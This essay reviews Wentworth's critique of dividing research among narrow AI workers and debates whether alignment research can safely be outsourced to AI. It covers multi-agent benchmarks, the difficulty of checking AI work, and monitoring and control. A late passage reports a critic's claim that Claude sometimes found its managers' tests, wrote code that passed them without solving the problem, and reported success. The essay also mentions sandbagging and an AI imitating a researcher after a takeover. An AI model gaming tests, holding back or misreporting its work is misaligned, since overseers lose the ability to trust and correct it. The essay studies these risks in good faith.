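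These workers had even smaller tasks than those Wentworth described, and they still succeeded. But the researchers supplied both the strategy and the way to split the problem, and the position of the disks gave each worker all the information it needed. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can invent one. They left open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or can be split only in a way that nobody can feasibly find.

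Most work passes between people as summaries, which can leave something out. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) compared this loss with the risk of making one AI agent remember everything. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, often using software tools. In their example, the agent checks a ledger of transactions. They first chose plausible figures for the risks, on a scale where risks can be added together. Each transaction gives the agent more to keep track of and raises its risk of failing at every later step by 0.2 points. Handing over to a fresh agent avoids this buildup, but adds 2 points of risk for lost information and 0.15 points for reading the handoff note.

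Over L steps, the lone agent's extra risk comes to 0.1 × L(L − 1) points, while a team with a fresh agent at every step adds 2.15 × (L − 1) points of risk through handoffs. The team therefore does better only on ledgers of 22 steps or more. If models could read long records without losing accuracy, the team would not do better at any length.

Anchan and Sen then tested a small open model on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 steps, with 100 ledgers at each length. Some transactions cancelled or released an amount from up to 12 steps earlier and identified it only by a code, so the notes had to carry the right amounts forward. The researchers measured the lone agent and single handoffs, and predicted from those measurements that a team of agents taking five steps each would beat the lone agent on ledgers longer than about ten steps. The team did win at all three lengths, and its success rate was within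 nine percentage points of the prediction each time. Anchan and Sen did not test shorter ledgers, where a lone agent might have won. The result suggests that handoffs between narrow workers need not make the work fail, though again the researchers decided where to split the task.

### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, covering nine models, six sets of tasks, and 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In two of the four team designs, a coordinating agent divided the work. The researchers gave teams and lone agents the same tools and the same total number of working rounds. The changes below are relative to the lone agent's average score.

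| Task | Lone agent's score | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied the effects on operations, because none of them needed the others' findings to begin. In Minecraft, a lone agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. With several agents, the coordinator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although the recipe was quick to look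 up and every agent could already see the inventory. Models can find a good split when a task has obvious separate parts, but they also split tasks that have none. This fits Wentworth's view that some problems split well and that nobody has a general ability to split the rest.

Wei Dai had asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough. Copies of one model working on one task have little reason to compete, so these teams come close to sharing goals, but they still lose information when they pass work to each other. Tran and Kiela (2026) argued in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a summary cannot contain more information about the task than the material it summarises, so a lone agent that makes full use of that material should do at least as well as a team with the same amount of thinking. In their tests on questions that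 require several linked facts, lone agents matched or beat teams. They expected teams to catch up when a lone agent uses long material badly or when the team gets more computing power.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found a larger loss in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Three copies of one model worked as a team. One planned and talked to the customer, one operated the database, and one advised on company policy. On average, the team scored 28 percentage points below a lone agent. Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's basic checks, the team scored lower in 12 and tied in one.

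A bad interface partly caused the failure. The planner never saw the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used, and when ordered to change a record, the team followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but did not run the full study with it, so a better-designed team might have done much better. Still, the failure closely resembles the one between Wentworth's designer and engineer, and it happened between copies of the same model with the same goal.

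Dai's second condition is harder to assess because most of these studies hold computing power fixed, whereas he assumed that labour was free. When Yang and Shi removed their team's limit, the team at best matched the lone agent, while using 5.5 times as much text. *PACE* (2026) pooled 360 comparisons between a team and one model that answered several times. Teams were ahead in 24% of them and trailed by about five percentage points on average. The exceptions included tasks with parts that agents could do in parallel and workflows designed by experts. These results show that a team is often a poor use of a fixed amount of computing power, but they provide little evidence about a tree with vastly more labour than any lone agent could use.

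### When the model makes the split

The clearest evidence on who should divide the work comes from *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), as Anchan and Sen report it. The task was to calculate results for several investors whose transactions were scattered through long tables of prices. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57.0 when it answered several times and kept the most common answer. When an expert split the task so that separate agents extracted and calculated the figures for each investor, it scored 96.5 and cost only 16% more. Six automated systems for organising teams of agents gained at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost.

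The gap of more than 30 points suggests that a good split is valuable and that these systems couldn't produce one, as Wentworth would expect. But many of them hardly tried to split the task. They mostly had several agents attempt all of it and then combined the answers. A good split also doesn't help if the workers can't do their own pieces, and the expert's design raised the score of an older model, GPT-4o, only from 22.1 to 22.6.

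Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, had more success with splits that the model made itself. Their method stores a very long document outside the model's context window. The model writes code to search the document and cut it up, then calls copies of itself on the pieces, much as a worker in HCH would. On four kinds of long-document task, GPT-5 did better with this method than with the main alternatives, with a median gain of 26% over a method that repeatedly summarises the text and 13% over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

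This is a counterexample to the idea that the split must come from a person. The copies saw only fragments, but the model at the top could look anywhere in the document. The person at the top of HCH could not do that with the whole problem. The tree was also shallow, because by default the copies could not make further copies. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reported that overthinking and redundant calls led to long delays and a great deal of wasted text.

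A multiplication experiment comes closer to a full tree. In a preliminary extension of the Towers of Hanoi work, Meyerson and colleagues had agents break a multiplication of large numbers into two simpler tasks, and then break those up in turn. Other agents voted on which splits to use and how to combine the answers, so narrow workers chose the splits as well as carrying them out. The results were promising. But long multiplication already has well-known methods for breaking it into steps, and Wentworth thinks most research problems lack such methods.

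## What the argument means for automating alignment research

Each worker in HCH had only 15 minutes, but current AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a developer can give one agent an entire problem. Many safety plans now rely on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research meant to make AI systems safe. In a 2026 statement that Jack Clark reproduced in his newsletter, senior staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research in general.

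Wentworth argues that workers who each see a small piece of a problem cannot do hard research together, and that a person who lacks expertise cannot reliably get good research from anyone else. Both objections apply to HCH, but only the second applies to a long-running agent that can work on the whole problem.

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations. The agent can read the logs, form a theory, run experiments and change the question when the results surprise it. Like Byrnes at his engineering job, it can move between parts of the problem without anyone having to invent 1,023 interfaces first. The objection about narrow workers applies only when the work is too much for one agent to keep track of. But someone at the company still has to judge whether the agent investigated the right thing and whether its answer is correct. A more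 capable agent may make this harder, because its mistakes are subtler and its reports longer.

### The 2025 forecast about agents

Some readers of the rant expected agents to fail for the reasons Wentworth gave. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case* (2025), predicted that language models would remain useful tools rather than become independent workers. Ruthenis expected them to do well on tasks with easily checked answers, but to lose track of a task once it became much more complicated than anything they had learned. Ruthenis also expected GPT-5 and GPT-6 to bring only subtle improvements.

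In the discussion, one participant cited the rant to argue that a scheme for AI agents wouldn't work because it needed competent problem factorization and its designers had treated this as an afterthought. Another imagined that Bob, a clever newcomer, replaced Alice halfway through a long project. If Bob could continue after a short talk and a look at her notes, the commenter thought, future models could probably do the project too. The commenter expected models to keep struggling with projects that require weeks of accumulated, interlocking knowledge.

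A third participant thought that Wentworth underrated bureaucracies because the news covers their failures but not their routine successes. Someone else suggested that offices work when staff can ignore a bad division of labour and do what is useful, which HCH does not allow. An agent with access to the whole problem can also ignore a bad division of labour.

The forecast has held up badly for software and other work with checkable answers. Models now write most of the leading laboratories' code. In a 2026 update in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis accepted that current methods can produce superhuman hacking, superhuman AI research of the present kind, and superhuman but "workmanlike" mathematics, but still doubted that they could produce new concepts. Ruthenis described AI's mathematical results as laborious constructions from known pieces. A commenter added that experts could follow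 these results quickly, whereas mathematicians have to spend weeks learning new ways to think to understand great human work.

Ruthenis included in this category even an AI result on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, which no person had achieved despite a $1 million prize. The forecast in *A Bear Case* had included the caveat that the rest might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics. But people agree on what counts as a correct mathematical proof, an advantage that alignment research lacks.

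### From bureaucracies to uninformed clients

Wentworth soon shifted his attention from the workers to the person who asks for the work. In another 2022 post, he considered having a language model predict future research, for example by prompting it for something he would publish in 2050. He called this easily the best of the "dumb alignment ideas", because accurately predicted research would reflect intentions about as good as the researchers' own. But to be useful, the model has to predict far beyond the writing it was trained on. If it predicts too well, it may predict that an AI will have taken over by 2050, and write what that AI would write if it were posing as Wentworth.

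Wentworth expressed the limits of this approach in bits. If the model assigns probability p to humanity avoiding a takeover, the approach has to supply −log₂ p bits of improvement. A chance of 1 in 32 requires 5 bits, and a chance of 1 in a million requires about 20. In the second case, telling the model that no takeover happens doesn't help much, because the most likely explanation may be a nuclear war or an asteroid, either of which would also disrupt the research. He concluded that imitation helps mainly when people are already close to solving alignment.

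In the best reply, a commenter proposed simulating a researcher who wakes up at the same moment again and again, with a written record of all earlier work but no memory of it. The model then doesn't have to predict a distant future that may contain a powerful AI, and it can occasionally check its accuracy with the real researcher. This largely removes the impostor but brings back the handoffs in Ought's relay, although the simulated researcher could have much longer than ten minutes. The impostor is also a less direct danger with today's agents, which developers train to complete tasks as well as to predict text.

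*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) makes its argument without discussing bureaucracy. It begins with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. Nobody can draw them, but the clients don't know enough to see why. An honest expert may fail to explain the problem, and a dishonest one can hand over something that only looks right.

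In Wentworth's AI example, a person asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds no attempt to deceive, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text usually follows such a question, and its answer had nothing to do with the plan's real effects. Wentworth thought that at least 30% of the people who wanted to outsource alignment would notice this mistake, but he expected real ones to be subtler, and trial and error can't correct mistakes that nobody notices.

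Wentworth considered better software as a remedy, citing a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever looked like the one beside it. Designers solved the problem by putting a small rubber wheel on the lever. They could do this because they knew which mistake to prevent, and the designer of a tool for alignment research would also need to know which mistakes to prevent. He therefore advised people who hope to outsource alignment to study it themselves. Even partial knowledge should help, since a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to question the model's answer.

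One commenter, who also preferred that people solve alignment themselves, replied that if people cannot recognise a good solution, they will fail with or without AI. Another was more hopeful about automation, arguing that if today's researchers would succeed with much more time, they would also have a reasonable chance with many AI assistants of about human ability. Both replies are strong objections to treating human research as the safe alternative. Wentworth's advice to learn more first is harder to fault, and even the second commenter wanted people to do alignment research now, partly so that they would be better at automating it later.

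### Whether checking is easier than producing

The most common answer to Wentworth is that people can check work they could not have done. A later reviewer of the outsourcing post pointed out that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were generally false, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong answer. The reviewer suggested training an AI to explain its work as usefully as possible, but worried that an AI that explains familiar problems well might not do so for alignment, where people can't easily tell whether an explanation is good. A reckless company might also ask its own AI for advice and follow a reckless plan.

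Wentworth came to see whether checking work is generally easy as his main disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he wrote that if he picked an object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that were worth paying to avoid. He had missed them because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He thought there was almost no chance that Christiano was right that checking is generally easy, but he still gave a "significantly-nonzero" probability that people would successfully outsource most alignment work.

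A commenter answered that shoppers don't need the best product, only a better one than they could make. When the commenter researched popular products, they mostly found clever features that hadn't been obvious. Both sides could be right about household goods, because a fridge can have hidden flaws and still be worth buying. In alignment, the outcome depends much more on how serious the flaw is.

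Some invented numbers illustrate how good the checking has to be. Suppose an AI produces 100 proposals, five of them sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones.

| Share of bad proposals the reviewer accepts | Sound proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 0.95 | 83% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 47.5 | 9% |

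In all three rows, checking a proposal may take far less effort than producing it, but the result is trustworthy only in the first row. Expertise moves a reviewer up the table, and an AI that learns to make weak work look convincing moves the reviewer down.

Critics call such work "slop", meaning research with flaws so subtle that it is hard to tell from good research. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) summarises Wentworth's view that slop is more likely to lead to disaster than AI systems that secretly plot against their developers. A commenter on that post asked why an AI that produces slop about safety would produce working ideas for improving itself, and answered that aligning a superintelligent AI is a harder technical problem than building one, partly because builders can learn by trial and error. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth accepted that people would need to outsource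 some work if powerful AI arrives soon. He still expected human understanding to be the main limit, because people have to distinguish slop from progress.

### Building trust in steps

Supporters of automation propose doing it in stages rather than handing everything to an AI and reading the result. In 2022 the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed starting with a system just aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. In a talk on automating alignment, Joe Carlsmith proposed starting with work that researchers can check through experiments or formal methods. The results would then help them automate conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate.

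Researchers may be able to study much of alignment through experiments. Christiano thought they could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and measure whether their remedies worked. If models behaved well only for strategic reasons, he gave a better than 50% chance that researchers could study that the same way.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) also took comfort that other fields share the problem of evaluating AI's work, because companies that want to automate those fields will spend heavily on solving it. Until they solve it, the same difficulty may slow research on making AI more capable. But he warned that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the solutions may come too late. A commenter elsewhere noted that revenue and chip production eventually show whether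 capabilities research is succeeding, whereas people have to rely on fallible judgement to tell whether alignment research is.

Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, objects to the common claim that every company plans to have AI do its "alignment homework". He thinks about AI systems that do research much as he thinks about new staff. He wants to hire people more competent than he is, but he knows that some may be disruptive and that others' work may look good only because he is bad at judging it, and nobody would describe his safety plan as hiring people and having them do the work.

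Google DeepMind's published approach to misalignment is to train a well-behaved model, partly by using AI to help people supervise AI, and to limit the damage through monitoring and access controls if the training fails. Shah says AI-driven alignment research is mainly a background assumption in the document. The assumption is that if AI speeds up work on capabilities, it can speed up safety work too. His own approach is to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, address those risks, and repeat. At some point, methods that worked on AI systems too weak to take over must also work on a system that could. He thinks this step is much smaller than the one from Gemini 3, a Google model, to superintelligence.

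One critic extended the hiring comparison to ten thousand copies of a new employee who thinks 50 times faster than everyone else. Some of the copies work in personnel, where one bad choice could shape every later round of hiring. Shah answered that this isn't so different from running Google, and that human staff also flatter their bosses, prepare for interviews and hide poor work. He thought developers had far better tools for controlling AI than managers have for controlling people. That makes gradual delegation more reasonable, but the controls still depend on someone noticing when the work is wrong.

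### A task with a score and a task without one

Weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one, is an example of research that is easy to check. It stands in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and a strong model reaches 80% after training on correct answers. If a new method brings the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's answers, it recovers (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or three-quarters, of the gap.

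Agents could try a hundred methods on a set of questions, and a person could rank the methods by score without understanding any of them. An agent might cheat by finding the correct answers, or its method might work only on those questions. Researchers can guard against both by testing the winning method on questions they kept hidden from the agents. They would still have to decide whether the experiment resembles the supervision they care about.

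A theory paper is different. *Automated Alignment Research, Abductively* presents several that an automated research assistant wrote. One examines when a chatbot will choose a search query that earns more money over one that would inform the user better. It uses three quantities:

- ΔV is how much more the user gains from the informative query.
- ΔB is how much more money the other query earns.
- w is how much weight the system gives to money.

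If the system picks the query with the highest total of user value plus w times revenue, it works against the user whenever 0 < ΔV < wΔB, where ΔV is the user value lost and ΔB is the revenue gained. With a weight of 0.4 and 10 units of extra revenue, it will give up to 4 units of user value.

A reader can check that algebra in a minute, but it cannot show whether a real chatbot has one stable weight for money, or whether search queries are the right place to look for this kind of harm. If the question is wrong, a hundred agents could improve the proof without making the paper more useful. Wentworth had described this danger in his own field, where a researcher sets out to define "goal-directedness" and arrives at a formula that fits the phrase but doesn't serve the purpose people wanted a definition for.

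Carlsmith's two steps could help with part of this. An experiment could vary the money and the user's loss to test the doubtful assumption that a single value of w fits a chatbot's choices. Someone would still have to decide whether the result matters for safety.

### Whether AI workers share the goal

Dai had suggested that AI workers could avoid the conflicting interests of human organisations. The critic who imagined ten thousand fast employees thought that Claude, Anthropic's model, already did not fully avoid them. The critic's rough impression was that Claude knowingly misled its managers about 2% of the time. For instance, it might find the tests its managers planned to use, write code that passed them without solving the problem, and report success. The critic added that this had become less common, and that managers could compensate by having several copies review each other's work.

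Another commenter objected that the critic had picked examples that made Claude look bad. A human programmer adding a feature also wonders whether it will help with a promotion and whether to leave messy code for the next person, while Claude's written reasoning is almost entirely about the task. This supports Dai's point about office politics, but a model with no career may still try to pass the test instead of solving the problem.

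Another comment distinguished AI systems that don't try very hard at alignment research from those that try but make innocent mistakes. The commenter thought the innocent mistakes might be more dangerous, because people can notice a lack of effort even on easy tasks. With code, a second copy of the model can often point out obvious faults that the first copy passed over. A supervisor reading a weak theory paper has less help, and can't easily tell whether the model held back, made an honest mistake or answered the wrong question.
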